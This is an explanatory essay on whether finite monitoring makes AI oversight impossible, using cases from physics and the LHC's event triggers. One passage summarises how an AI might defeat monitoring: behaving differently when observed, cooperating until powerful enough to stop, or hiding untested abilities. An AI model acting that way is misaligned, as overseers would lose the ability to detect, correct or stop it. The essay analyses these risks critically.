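# Limits on monitoring a complex system in full detail, and what they mean for overseeing AI

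## The claim that no controller can watch everything

A controller is anything that uses observations to choose actions that keep a system within chosen bounds, such as a thermostat, a pilot or a central bank. The observations come from a monitor, which may be a person, an instrument or a program. No monitor takes in everything about the thing it observes, because sensors deliver a limited flow of information, memory fills up, and the physical world holds far more detail than either can handle. This is fairly uncontroversial, but some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) draw the much stronger conclusion that nothing can keep advanced AI safe, including the people who run it and the AI itself. Their argument is about oversight, which means monitoring an AI system and having the power to correct or stop it.

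The idea of complete observation dates back to at least 1814, when the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every particle at one instant, and could calculate the whole past and future from them. In the 1940s, cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems in machines and living things, shifted attention from knowing a system's state to steering it. Its founder, Norbert Wiener, described control as the use of feedback to hold a system to a purpose. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, drew on limits from several fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, catalogued more than forty claimed impossibility results and traced most of them to a mismatch in capacity, where something small has to represent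 something larger.

A smaller group calls its field "limits to control". In *Limits to Control*, Remmelt Ellen gives the field three aims: to find fundamental limits to controlling fully autonomous AI, to find tendencies in such AI that those limits leave unchecked, and to use both to derive a theorem that long-term AI safety is impossible. The announcement of the *Limits to Control Workshop*, held at the University of Louisville in June 2025, lists Yampolskiy, Anders Sandberg and Forrest Landry among the participants.

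### Terms

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to say which state a system is in, given what one already knows. A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, but a toss of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, because guessing heads would nearly always be right.

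Bandwidth, or channel capacity, is the most bits per second that a sensor or link can carry reliably. A home internet connection might carry 100 million. Storage is the number of bits a memory can hold. A phone with 128 gigabytes holds about a trillion, so that connection could fill it in under three hours.

Data are compressible if one can describe them exactly in fewer bits than listing them takes. The phrase "a thousand heads" fully describes one very unusual run of coin tosses, but a typical run of a thousand tosses has no description much shorter than the list itself.

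A microstate is the complete description of a system at its finest level of detail, such as the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas or the order of all 52 cards in a shuffled pack. Coarse-graining replaces that detail with a few summary quantities. For example, a card player might track only the number of aces left in the pack, which takes fewer than three bits to record, compared with about 226 bits for the full order.

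### The control loop

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A controller achieves its goals through a loop with three functions. Sensing takes readings from the environment, decision-making uses the readings to choose an action, and intervention carries the action out. The loop then repeats, and the new readings include whatever the last action changed. For example, a thermostat reads 18 degrees, compares that with a setting of 20, switches the heating on, and reads again.

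Sensing is partial in almost every real setting, and Chin and colleagues hold that the goal should determine what to sense. They list several ways sensing can fail: distortion and bias, insufficient granularity, indicators that lag behind events, and loss of a sensor. Finite bandwidth and storage most directly risk causing insufficient granularity, which Chin and colleagues illustrate with a truck driver who has forgotten his glasses. He can still see other vehicles, but he cannot make out a child running onto the road, as he must to drive safely.

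They also describe a shepherd who uses a dog to move a flock where he wants it without directing each sheep. A delivery company likewise delivers its parcels on time without deciding how its drivers steer. In these cases too, the controller lacks fine detail but hardly needs it.

Richer sensing does not always prevent a controller from failing, either. Chin and colleagues cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car's driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but because its model was wrong, it failed to classify her correctly as a pedestrian or to predict her path.

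Chin and colleagues hold that a decision-maker needs a good model of whatever it manipulates. They cite the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. Brcic and Yampolskiy read the theorem more narrowly, as a result about the simplest of the *optimal* regulators. A regulator can be good enough without being optimal, so on their reading the theorem does not set a minimum level of detail for adequate control.

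### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in steps, the argument from finite monitoring to unsafe AI begins like this:

1. Every sensor carries a finite number of bits per second.
2. Storage is finite.
3. The world does not compress enough to fit into that storage.
4. So every model of the world omits detail.
5. Omitted detail can matter to what happens next.
6. So no controller can guarantee control.

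Premises 1 and 2 are claims about physics. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) treats any physical system that observes and acts as having finite memory, computing power and bandwidth, because removing those limits would take infinite energy and size. Li writes that such a system "cannot mirror reality but must model it".

Premise 3 holds for an exact description but fails for many useful ones. Li starts from the observation that the world compresses rather well, so one can predict how a gas will expand without following its particles. Formally, a map takes microstates to a much smaller set of macrostates, which evolve by laws of their own. The later pressure of the gas depends on its earlier pressure, temperature and volume, and for practical purposes not on where each molecule was. Where such a map exists, a controller that keeps only the macrostate loses almost nothing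 relevant to the macrostate. Whether one exists depends on the particular system and quantity, so a premise about "the world" does not settle it.

Step 4 follows, though omission is less of a defect than it sounds. To learn what an action does in a given situation, a learner has to meet that situation more than once. Li uses a formula from the birthday problem, in which the chance of any repeat among *T* raw observations is about 1 − exp(−*T*²/2*N*) when there are *N* equally likely possibilities. A crude camera with a hundred pixels, each black or white, can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different images. If every image were equally likely, a learner that saw a thousand images a second for a century would have about four chances in a million of ever seeing the same one twice. Real images are far less random, though the cameras that take them have millions of pixels. For situations to recur, the learner has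 to sort images into classes such as "door open" and "door shut", which discards nearly everything in the image.

Step 6 does not follow from premise 5. Premises 1 to 5 all hold for a thermostat, which takes in a few bits, stores almost nothing, and has no sensor to detect an open window. If someone opens a window in winter, the room still stays warm, because the thermostat detects the drop in temperature and the heating makes up the loss. Feedback lets a controller respond to an effect without identifying its cause. An omitted detail defeats the thermostat only if it shifts the room temperature by more than anyone will tolerate, and does so either too fast for the loop to respond or too strongly for the heating to reverse. This can happen, but premises 1 to 5 do not imply that it will.

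The word "guarantee" is also ambiguous. If it means success whatever happens, even the thermostat fails, because a power cut would stop it, and so does every other controller ever built. If it means a failure rate low enough for the purpose, step 6 needs numbers, and the five premises contain none. Brcic and Yampolskiy do specify the standard for one large group of their results. They conclude that the theorems about limits of deduction rule out guarantees of 100 per cent, but a system can fall short of that by a great deal or by almost nothing.

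### Four conclusions

Writers on the subject often conflate four conclusions: that no one can record everything, that no one can predict everything, that no one can keep chosen quantities within bounds, and that no one can oversee an AI. Each conclusion needs more premises than the one before it.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough for the conclusion about recording. A conclusion about prediction also needs the premise that the unrecorded detail changes what is being predicted, and that premise is false for the expanding gas.

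Another limit on prediction does not depend on storage. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert proved that Laplace was wrong in a limited sense, even about a universe with no chaos and no quantum effects. Any device that observes, predicts or remembers is itself part of the universe, so some of the yes-or-no questions it can be set up to answer are about the device. If it is asked whether its answer to this very question will be "no", either answer is false. The proof resembles Alan Turing's demonstration that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever halt, and it assumes no particular laws of physics. Wolpert restated the result in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) as a limit on what a physical agent can predict, observe, control or remember with guaranteed correctness. The result rules out Laplace's intelligence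 if that intelligence is part of the universe it calculates. It matters very little to an engineer heating a building, because it shows only that each device has some question it cannot answer correctly, and gives no reason to think that the room temperature is one of them.

Control can also succeed where prediction fails. Nobody can predict the outdoor temperature at noon six weeks from now, but a heated house will still be at 20 degrees. To show that control fails, one has to show that disturbances reach the chosen quantity faster than the controller can sense and cancel them. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which reviews classical cybernetics, expresses the condition for successful control in bits, stating that the information rate needed to suppress the disturbances must not exceed the channel's capacity. (Ashby's law of requisite variety makes a related demand on the controller's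 range of responses.) The required information rate may be tiny compared with the rate at which the system generates detail.

The conclusion about AI needs premises specific to AI, because an AI might behave differently when it is monitored, unlike the air in a room with a thermometer. Yampolskiy (2024) collects reasons why monitoring might fail in *On monitorability of AI*. A system may recognise that it is being monitored and change its behaviour, much as Volkswagen programmed its engines to cut emissions only during tests. It may also cooperate until it has enough power to stop, or have abilities that nobody thought to test for. These are serious worries, but they do not come from finite storage, since a monitor with unlimited memory could still misread what it had stored. Yampolskiy also defines monitorability as the capacity to identify advanced capabilities and unsafe effects before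 they occur. Overseers who lack that foresight may still be able to confine a system or switch it off, so the case against oversight has to rule out those options too.

In his earlier survey, Yampolskiy concludes that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", short of 100 per cent safe, and that this is not safe enough where human survival is at stake. The second claim depends on how much risk people should accept, which no theorem about what can be controlled establishes. He also deliberately chooses the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable. Brcic and Yampolskiy later listed the uncontrollability of AI among their results, but marked it as proved without full rigour and under degenerate conditions.

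The strict standard still has some merit, because small risks add up over time. A one per cent chance of catastrophe each year leaves a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century. In the earlier page *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen takes "long term" to mean more than a thousand years in practice. A nine-in-ten chance of lasting a thousand years would require keeping the yearly risk near one in ten thousand, which is very demanding but less strict than requiring zero risk.

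*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) conflates separate conclusions more plainly. One of the preprint's five "pillars" is that safety rules contain more incompressible information than any feasible network could store. Yao counts this among the proofs that alignment, the project of making AI systems act as people intend, is impossible. This wrongly assumes that a system must store every rule to behave safely, which is like assuming that a heater must store a full description of the air in a room to warm it. The preprint elsewhere calls safety "a highly compressible concept", which is hard to reconcile with the pillar.

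Examining eight cases one at a time helps distinguish the four conclusions. Four cases come from physics and engineering: a litre of air, the Large Hadron Collider, weather forecasting, and an unstable machine that a controller must steady over a slow link. The other four come from AI: the internal activity of a language model, a fleet of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser), a data centre under an international treaty, and a superintelligent system that has to monitor its own parts, the case that most concerns Landry and Ellen. For each case, one can estimate how much there is to observe and how much a monitor can record, work out what is missed, and then ask whether control needed it.

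## A litre of air: recording every molecule

A sealed litre of air is about the simplest system that nobody could record in full detail, and a few measured constants are enough to estimate how much detail it contains. At 25 °C and ordinary pressure, the litre holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, mostly nitrogen, moving at an average of roughly 475 metres a second.

### The size of one snapshot

A finite number of bits is enough to record the microstate of a gas. Positions and velocities do not need endless decimal places, because in quantum mechanics two combinations of position and velocity no longer count as different states below a certain fineness. Chemists can measure the logarithm of the number of microstates with a heater and a thermometer. They warm a substance from near absolute zero and add up the heat it absorbs, dividing each portion by the temperature at that moment. The total is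 the thermodynamic entropy *S*, which obeys *S* = *k* ln *W*, where *W* is the number of microstates and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Dividing *S* by *k* ln 2 gives the entropy in bits, a conversion the physicist Seth Lloyd uses in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*.

The chemical database Cheméo, citing the US standards agency NIST, lists nitrogen's entropy as 191.61 joules per kelvin per mole (6.02 × 10²³ molecules). One bit per molecule equals 5.76 joules per kelvin per mole, so nitrogen's entropy is about 33 bits per molecule (191.61 / 5.76). About 26 of those bits describe where the molecule is and how it is travelling, and the other 7 describe its rotation. The oxygen and argon in real air add roughly one more bit per molecule, which is small enough to ignore.

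For the whole litre this comes to about 8 × 10²³ bits, which is 10²³ bytes or 100 zettabytes. The market research firm IDC put the world's installed storage capacity in 2021 at 7.9 zettabytes (*Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026*). All of that storage could have held one snapshot of about 80 millilitres of air, roughly what fits in an espresso cup.

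Capacity has grown since then, though recent totals are harder to find. IDC estimated capacity at 6.7 zettabytes for 2020, and Digitalisation World's *Data storage crisis ahead?* reported an IDC forecast of 19.2 per cent growth a year, which would give about 16 zettabytes in 2025. That figure may be too high, since IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025) describes capacity growth as marked by "uncertainty and restraint". Even with 16 zettabytes, storing a single snapshot would take six times the available capacity. People also do not try to keep most of the data they already produce. According to IDC figures in Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC* (2021), less than 2 per cent of the data created in 2020 survived into 2021.

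Bandwidth is as inadequate as storage. Lloyd points out that a memory of 10²³ bits would take thousands of years to read at a trillion bits a second. Reading the snapshot of the litre at that speed would take about 26,000 years.

### What it costs to keep the record current

The snapshot also goes out of date almost at once. Kinetic theory gives the average distance a molecule travels between collisions as 1/(√2 π*d*²*n*), where *d* is its diameter (about 0.37 nanometres for nitrogen) and *n* is the number of molecules per cubic metre. This distance is 67 nanometres, which a molecule covers in about 0.14 billionths of a second. By then most of the molecules have collided and changed direction. To keep the record current, a controller would have to replace it some seven billion times a second.

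Replacing a record means erasing the old one, and in 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasure must release a minimum amount of heat. Erasure sets a memory cell to 0, whether it held 0 or 1 before. The underlying laws of physics never merge two states into one, so the difference between the two cases must persist, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules around the cell. That adds at least *k* ln 2 to the entropy of the surroundings, which at temperature *T* means at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) gives the value at room temperature as 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

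Experiments support the figure. In *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) built a one-bit memory from a single microscopic particle that could sit in either of two adjacent traps. As they erased the bit more slowly, the average heat released levelled off at Landauer's value.

By this measure, erasing one snapshot of the litre takes about 2.4 kilojoules, roughly what an electric kettle uses in a second. But erasing one every 0.14 billionths of a second takes about 1.7 × 10¹³ watts, which is close to the rate at which all of humanity uses energy.

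Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate that modern computers use about a billion times Landauer's minimum energy. On such hardware, the recording would take some hundred thousand times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Chen and Limmer (2026), in *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory*, traced much of the excess to the way memory chips store bits. In their simulation of dynamic memory, which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor, an abrupt erasure wastes the capacitor's energy. At the lower of the two voltages they compared, this loss averages about 30 times Landauer's minimum. Lowering the voltage gradually recovers much of that energy, but doing so takes too long when everything has to be overwritten seven billion times a second.

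Keeping the record current may take less than 10¹³ watts, which is the minimum for the crude method of wiping everything and writing it again. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, explains why other methods could use less power. Copying data into a blank memory merges no states, so in principle it can be done without generating heat. So can erasing one of two copies known to be identical, since the other copy still determines what was there. Bennett also notes that one can rewrite any deterministic computation as a series of reversible steps, provided the computer keeps a copy of its input. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a supporting experiment from 2012, in which Orlov and colleagues moved electric charge across a resistor without erasing information and found that the heat could fall far below *kT*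 ln 2.

If the litre were perfectly isolated, each snapshot would determine the next. A reversible computer could then in principle update the record without erasing anything, and it would not need to observe the gas after the first snapshot. Real walls exchange heat with the gas, which keeps introducing new information that must be stored or erased. The amount depends on the walls, and no general theorem shows that handling it requires 10¹³ watts.

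### Ceilings set by physics

Physicists have also calculated limits on how much any device could store or compute. These limits are far above what any practical monitor could reach.

The most general limit on the entropy of a weakly gravitating object is the Bekenstein bound, which Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981. As *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) writes it, the entropy of a system that fits in a sphere of radius *R* is at most 2π*kRE*/ħ*c*, where *E* is the system's total energy, including the energy of its mass, *c* is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The litre of air weighs about 1.2 grams, so the bound allows it about 2 × 10³⁹ bits, more than a thousand trillion times its actual entropy. Bekenstein discusses a long series of attempted counterexamples in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, and *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) calls the bound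 a conjecture whose truth depends on how one defines *E* and *R*.

Lloyd calculated the limits for an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. It could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, because a system's energy limits how fast it can move from one distinguishable state to another. He estimated that it could hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits, but only if all its matter turned into radiation at more than half a billion degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion.

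He also considers a much less extreme device that stores one bit on each atom of ordinary matter, about 10²⁵ bits per kilogram. The snapshot of the litre would need about 80 grams of this memory, nearly 70 times the mass of the air it describes. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd finds that all the matter in the universe can register about 10⁹⁰ bits, and that an accurate simulation of the universe would need at least as many.

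### Why the snapshot will not compress

A cleverer encoding would not help much, and the proof needs only counting. There are 2ⁿ different strings of *n* bits. A compression method gives each string a description, and a fixed rule turns each description back into one string, so two strings can never share a description. The number of descriptions shorter than *n* bits, including the empty one, is

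1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1,

which is one too few. For strings of three bits, for example, there are eight strings and only seven shorter descriptions. So every method fails to shorten at least one string of each length.

The same count shows that no method can shorten most strings by much. Only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 descriptions have *n* − *k* bits or fewer, so the share of *n*-bit strings that a method can shorten by *k* bits or more is below 2¹⁻ᵏ. That share is less than one in a million when *k* = 21, so no method can shrink even one in a million of all possible megabyte files by three bytes (24 bits) or more.

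Statistical mechanics treats all the microstates that fit the gas's measured energy and volume as equally likely, so a snapshot of the gas resembles a very long run of fair coin tosses. Even the best possible compression leaves an average of 33 bits per molecule. The premise that the world does not compress enough is therefore true for an exact record of a litre of air.

Most of the data that people want to keep can be compressed. The proof that most strings cannot be compressed counts all strings equally, but the world produces some kinds of string far more often than others, partly because of physical laws. A table of the Moon's position for every minute of a century has more than 50 million entries, but the law of gravity and the starting positions and velocities of a few bodies will reproduce it closely.

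Symmetry can also shorten the description. In a crystal, the same arrangement of atoms repeats in every direction, so describing one small block and how it repeats gives the positions of nearly all the atoms. At room temperature, graphite has an entropy of about one bit per atom, mostly from the atoms' vibration, compared with about 17 bits per atom for nitrogen gas.

The everyday world is far from maximum disorder. In a photograph of a wall, neighbouring pixels are usually almost the same colour, so a program can save space by storing the small differences between them. A reader commenting on *Embedded World-Models*, an essay about agents that are smaller than the world they have to model, points out that no method can compress everything, yet people zip files every day because "we live in a low-entropy universe".

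### Why a pressure gauge is enough

Someone who runs a tank of compressed air cares about its pressure, which is the combined effect of molecules striking the walls. Suppose that each of *N* molecules contributes an independent random amount with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The mean of the total is *Nm*. Variances of independent quantities add, so the standard deviation of the total is √*N* × *s*, and the relative fluctuation is

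(√*N* × *s*) / (*Nm*) = (*s*/*m*) / √*N*.

For a gas, *s*/*m* is close to one, so the relative fluctuation is about 1/√*N*. In a litre of air, this is six parts in a trillion, which is less than the pressure change from lifting the litre by a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. A chance deviation of one part in a billion would be over 150 standard deviations from the mean, and nobody could expect to see one in the lifetime of the universe.

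The fluctuations grow as the volume shrinks:

| Volume of air | Molecules | Typical fluctuation in pressure |
|---|---|---|
| One litre | 2.5 × 10²² | 0.0000000006% |
| Cube with sides of 1 micrometre | 25 million | 0.02% |
| Cube with sides of 100 nanometres | 25,000 | 0.6% |
| Cube with sides of 10 nanometres | 25 | 20% |

A pressure gauge averages the effects of the molecules mechanically, so it does not have to record them individually. Around 3 × 10²⁰ molecules strike each square centimetre of its diaphragm every thousandth of a second, and the diaphragm bends under their combined force. A reading that distinguishes a million levels of pressure takes 20 bits. Even a perfect gauge that could resolve the natural fluctuations in pressure would need only about 37 bits.

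So a controller needs practically none of the 8 × 10²³ bits to regulate the pressure. Premises 1 to 4 of the argument all hold for this gas, and the valve works anyway. The details the gauge doesn't measure would matter for predicting the path of a single molecule, because a tiny error in one position grows with every collision.

Other goals would require the missing detail. In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that watches individual molecules and opens a door between two chambers, letting fast ones through one way and slow ones the other. One chamber heats up and the other cools, and an engine could run on the temperature difference, apparently violating the second law of thermodynamics. Maxwell's "demon" needs the microstate to control the door, because a thermometer cannot show it when to open the door.

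A complete snapshot of the litre would let the demon extract at most *kT* ln 2 of work per bit, or only about 2.4 kilojoules in all. Bennett argues that the demon can make its observations without generating heat, but it must clear its memory before it can start again, and erasing 8 × 10²³ random bits takes the same 2.4 kilojoules. The philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton object that this explanation already relies on the second law, so it cannot be an independent defence of that law. Bennett thinks this is the best objection to Landauer's principle and largely accepts it, though he still finds the principle useful for identifying which step uses the energy.

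The same trade-off appears in a small-scale experiment. *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026) reports erasures that used on average over 20 per cent less energy than Landauer's minimum. The memory works through feedback, and the paper interprets the energy saving as the work of a demon that monitors the system.

### When averaging fails

Averaging works for the gas because it has a huge number of parts, each part depends only weakly on the others, and no single part contributes much of the total. Averaging fails when there are few parts, as the last row of the table shows. Chen and Limmer note that computer chips are approaching this point, with components so small that designers have to allow for thermal noise.

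Dependence between the parts can make a total as unsteady as having few parts does. If every pair of parts has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is *Ns*²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), and the relative fluctuation stops shrinking once *N* is well above 1/ρ. With a correlation of just 0.01, a million parts average out no better than a hundred independent ones. A bank's small reserve normally covers a day's withdrawals because depositors mostly withdraw money for unrelated reasons. In a bank run they react to the same news, and having more of them does not make the total any steadier. Something similar happens in a fluid near its critical point, where the difference between liquid and vapour disappears. The density fluctuates in step over distances far larger than a molecule, which turns the clear fluid milky.

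Averages also mislead when a few parts dominate. Most of the energy that earthquakes release in a typical year comes from the biggest few, so the average over a long run of quiet years is a poor estimate of the next year's total.

The most dangerous failure for a controller is amplification, in which a small part of the system changes the state of the whole. Suppose the litre contains petrol vapour as well as air. Its average temperature and pressure can look normal even when a spark of about a thousandth of a joule, in a space smaller than a pea, would set off an explosion. Petrol vapour ignites only when it makes up roughly 1 to 8 per cent of the mixture, so an operator can tell whether the litre could explode from a vapour sensor that delivers a few bits a second, without knowing the position of every molecule.

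## The Large Hadron Collider: choosing what to store

A pressure gauge works without tracking single molecules because only their combined effect matters. Particle physicists need the individual events, but their sensors produce far more data than anyone can keep. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, collided protons at almost the speed of light inside four large detectors. CERN switched it off on 29 June 2026 for an upgrade due to start operating in 2030, so the newest figures describe the run that has just ended.

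### From collision to disk

The protons travel in bunches, and bunches can cross inside a detector 40 million times a second. Some bunch positions are empty, so about 30 million crossings a second actually occur. *Overview of the trigger and DAQ systems in CMS* (Trocino, 2025) reports that about 63 pairs of protons collide in each crossing at peak intensity at CMS, one of two general-purpose detectors. That makes nearly two billion collisions a second. A CERN fact sheet gives up to 1.7 billion for ATLAS, the other general-purpose detector.

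An event, the detector's record of one crossing, takes up about a megabyte, so CMS produces about 30 terabytes a second. At that rate, it would produce an exabyte (a million terabytes) in nine hours. That is roughly all the LHC data that CERN holds, according to Business Today's *Unlocking universe secrets*. Yet the sensors already leave out nearly everything. CMS would have to run for about a century to produce as many bytes as one full snapshot of a litre of air.

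CMS reduces the flow with a trigger, an automatic rule that immediately selects which events to keep. The first stage runs on chips that engineers configure for one calculation, and it must finish in less than four microseconds. Meanwhile, the detector holds the full readings from up to 160 successive crossings in short-term memory. This stage uses only coarse readings from the calorimeters, which measure energy, and from the outer chambers that detect muons, heavy relatives of the electron that pass through most material. It doesn't use the tracker, which records the particles' paths close to the collision.

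The second stage is software, which works from the full readings. It takes about half a second per event, so some 50,000 processors work on different events at the same time. The program runs its quickest checks first and drops an event as soon as it fails. Donato (2026), in *Data squeezing in CMS*, gives the latest rates:

| Stage at CMS | Crossings per second | Share of all crossings | Size of each record |
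|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the detector | 30 million | 100% | 1 megabyte |
| Kept by the hardware | 100,000 | 0.3% | 1 megabyte |
| Stored in full | 9,000 | 0.03% | 1 megabyte |
| Stored in reduced form | 30,000 to 50,000 | 0.1% to 0.17% | 25 kilobytes |

Physicists therefore have no data to analyse from at least 99.8 per cent of crossings. The main limit is cost. The world's installed storage in 2021 could have held about eight years of unfiltered output from CMS, but only if it stored nothing else.

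### Designing a trigger and measuring what it misses

Most collisions produce familiar particles at low energy, while the LHC makes a Higgs boson only about once a second. The decay products of heavy particles tend to have high sideways momentum, so a typical rule keeps any event with a muon above a certain sideways momentum. The hardware stage at CMS passed any event that satisfied at least one of its 141 purpose-built rules (CMS, 2026).

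The rules share a fixed budget of events per second. Designers test each rule on simulated examples of what they hope to find, to see how many it catches, and on ordinary collisions, to see how much of the budget it uses. A higher threshold uses less of the budget but loses more of the signal. A program helps balance the two at LHCb, a detector that specialises in particles containing heavy "beauty" and "charm" quarks. *An Automated Bandwidth Division for the LHCb Upgrade Trigger* (2025) describes how the program divides the first stage's output among competing physics goals, and has to redo the division whenever conditions change.

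A trigger's efficiency is the share of events of a given kind that it keeps. This seems impossible to measure, because the rejected events no longer exist. LHCb's physicists get around the problem by using events that the trigger would have kept anyway. A collision that makes one beauty particle usually makes a second, and the second may satisfy a rule on its own. Among the events saved in this way, they count how often the first particle's decay products satisfied a rule too. As *The LHCb Experiment* (2026) defines it,

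efficiency = (events saved by both) / (events saved by the rest of the collision).

Suppose 1,000 decays of some kind were saved because the rest of the collision met the criteria. If the decay products would also have met the criteria in 800 of those cases, the efficiency is 80 per cent. The method assumes that the two ways of passing are independent, which is not quite true because the two beauty particles tend to have similar momenta. Physicists therefore do the calculation separately for narrow ranges of momentum. At CMS, the two stages together keep more than 90 to 95 per cent of electrons and muons that are well above the thresholds.

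CMS also keeps some events at random, whatever they contain. The standard name for these is "zero bias" data (*Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection*, 2025). Designers test new rules on the ordinary collisions in these data. The data also include the kinds of event that every rule would reject, which gives some protection against missing something unexpected.

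The rarer a surprise is, the less likely a random sample is to catch it. If something happened in three crossings per million, a random sample of a million crossings would miss it about 5 per cent of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). If the sample contains no such event, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that it happens in fewer than three crossings per million. But at 30 million crossings a second, it could still be happening almost 90 times a second, far more often than the LHC makes a Higgs boson. The same limit applies to anyone who reads a random sample of an AI agent's transcripts.

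### The event nobody planned for

Physicists have to write the trigger's rules before they see the data. They could write rules for the Higgs boson's predicted decays because theorists had proposed the mechanism behind it nearly half a century before its discovery in 2012. A phenomenon that nobody has predicted has no rule of its own, so the trigger discards it unless it happens to satisfy a rule written for something else. Vami (2026) points out in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that nobody can recover what the trigger discards.

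The standard muon rules at CMS make an assumption that is easy to overlook, which is that muons come from the line of the beam. A long-lived particle could travel some distance before decaying into muons, and their paths would not lead back to the beam. CMS has since added rules that drop the assumption, but only because physicists had thought of such particles.

A filter built for the wrong signal can be worse than no filter. Vami describes a test on simulated data containing jets, the sprays of particles that quarks produce. A selection designed for jets with two cores improved the search for a particle that makes such jets, but when the particle made three-cored jets, the search went markedly worse than with no selection. Physicists who discover such a mistake in stored data can run the analysis again, but they can't recover collisions that a trigger has discarded.

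### Keeping less about more events

In a method called scouting, CMS saves the list of particles that the second-stage software has already worked out and discards the raw readings. It can store 40 of these reduced records in the space of one full event. Donato reports that scouting covers up to half of the events that pass the hardware stage, yet uses only about 0.8 gigabytes a second. This low data rate lets CMS lower its thresholds. For the summed momentum of jets, the effective threshold falls from about 500 to 200 giga-electronvolts (GeV).

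CMS used the reduced records to make the first observation of a light particle, the eta meson, decaying into four muons. It also used them for the first LHC search below 60 GeV for new particles that decay into pairs of tau leptons, which are heavier than muons. The second-stage software had not identified the taus in those events. Physicists could reconstruct them later from the stored particle lists because the lists were not tailored to one analysis.

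If the fast software misinterprets a reading, nobody can go back to the original. CMS has partly guarded against this by adding the energy and timing of individual calorimeter readings to the reduced records, in case they contain something unusual.

When the LHC collides lead nuclei, many analyses need events that no rule has selected, so CMS shrinks the records instead. Most of the data come from thin silicon strips that register passing particles. Since 2023, CMS has replaced the signal on every strip in a cluster with the cluster's centre, width and average charge, which halves the size of an event and doubles the number of events CMS can collect. A newer format saves more space by recording each cluster's distance from the previous one instead of its position. In a 2025 test, this format and tighter packing of the other values reduced the size of an event by another 11 per cent.

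Scouting cannot recover anything the hardware stage has rejected. Since 2024, CMS has therefore run a demonstrator that saves the hardware's coarse estimates for every crossing, before any selection. Donato calculates that the capacity planned for after the upgrade, 51 gigabytes a second, would allow 1.7 kilobytes per crossing. Physicists would then have coarse data on every crossing, in addition to detailed data on a tiny fraction of them.

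### LHCb removes its hardware stage

LHCb's physicists chose to select events later, with better information. Their old hardware stage passed at most a million events a second, selected by calorimeter energy and muon momentum. It could not measure a beauty particle's most distinctive feature, which is that it typically travels several millimetres before it decays, so the tracks of its decay products do not point back to the collision. When the collider delivered more collisions, the energy and momentum thresholds had to rise to keep the stage within its limit. For decays into hadrons (particles made of quarks), the stricter thresholds would have cancelled out the benefit of the extra collisions.

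Before the latest run, LHCb replaced the electronics that read out the detector and removed the hardware stage. Every event now goes to graphics processors, which reconstruct the tracks and keep about 3 per cent, according to LHCb's *Filtering data in real time*. The kept events go into a 40-petabyte buffer, which can hold nearly four days of output at full rate. The buffer gives physicists time to calibrate the detector and determine its position to within micrometres before a second program applies about a thousand more selections. The system takes in four terabytes a second and sends about 10 gigabytes a second to permanent storage.

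So LHCb still discards more than 99.7 per cent of its data, but only after examining all of it. Of the data it stores, 68 per cent consists of reduced records, which keep only the parts of an event that a particular selection specifies.

*Feebly Interacting Particles* (2025) reports that LHCb collected about as much data in 2024 as in its first two runs combined (2011 to 2018). Some of that increase comes from a fivefold rise in the collision rate, though the old hardware would have wasted many of the extra collisions. CMS could not easily copy the design because an LHCb event is only about 160 kilobytes, and CMS would have to move more than seven times as much data every second.

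### Anomaly triggers at CMS

Neither method helps if an unforeseen event fails every rule. In 2024, CMS ran two neural networks in its hardware stage that score how unusual an event is, without any description of what to look for. Both use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. CMS trained the networks on zero-bias data, so they reconstruct ordinary collisions well and strange ones badly. The size of the error can serve as an anomaly score.

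AXOL1TL, the first network, takes as input up to 19 objects that the hardware has already identified, such as muons and jets, each described by its momentum and direction. To save time, the 2024 version ran only the half of the network that compresses the input. Training had pushed ordinary events towards the centre of the compressed space, so an event's distance from the centre could replace the rebuilding error.

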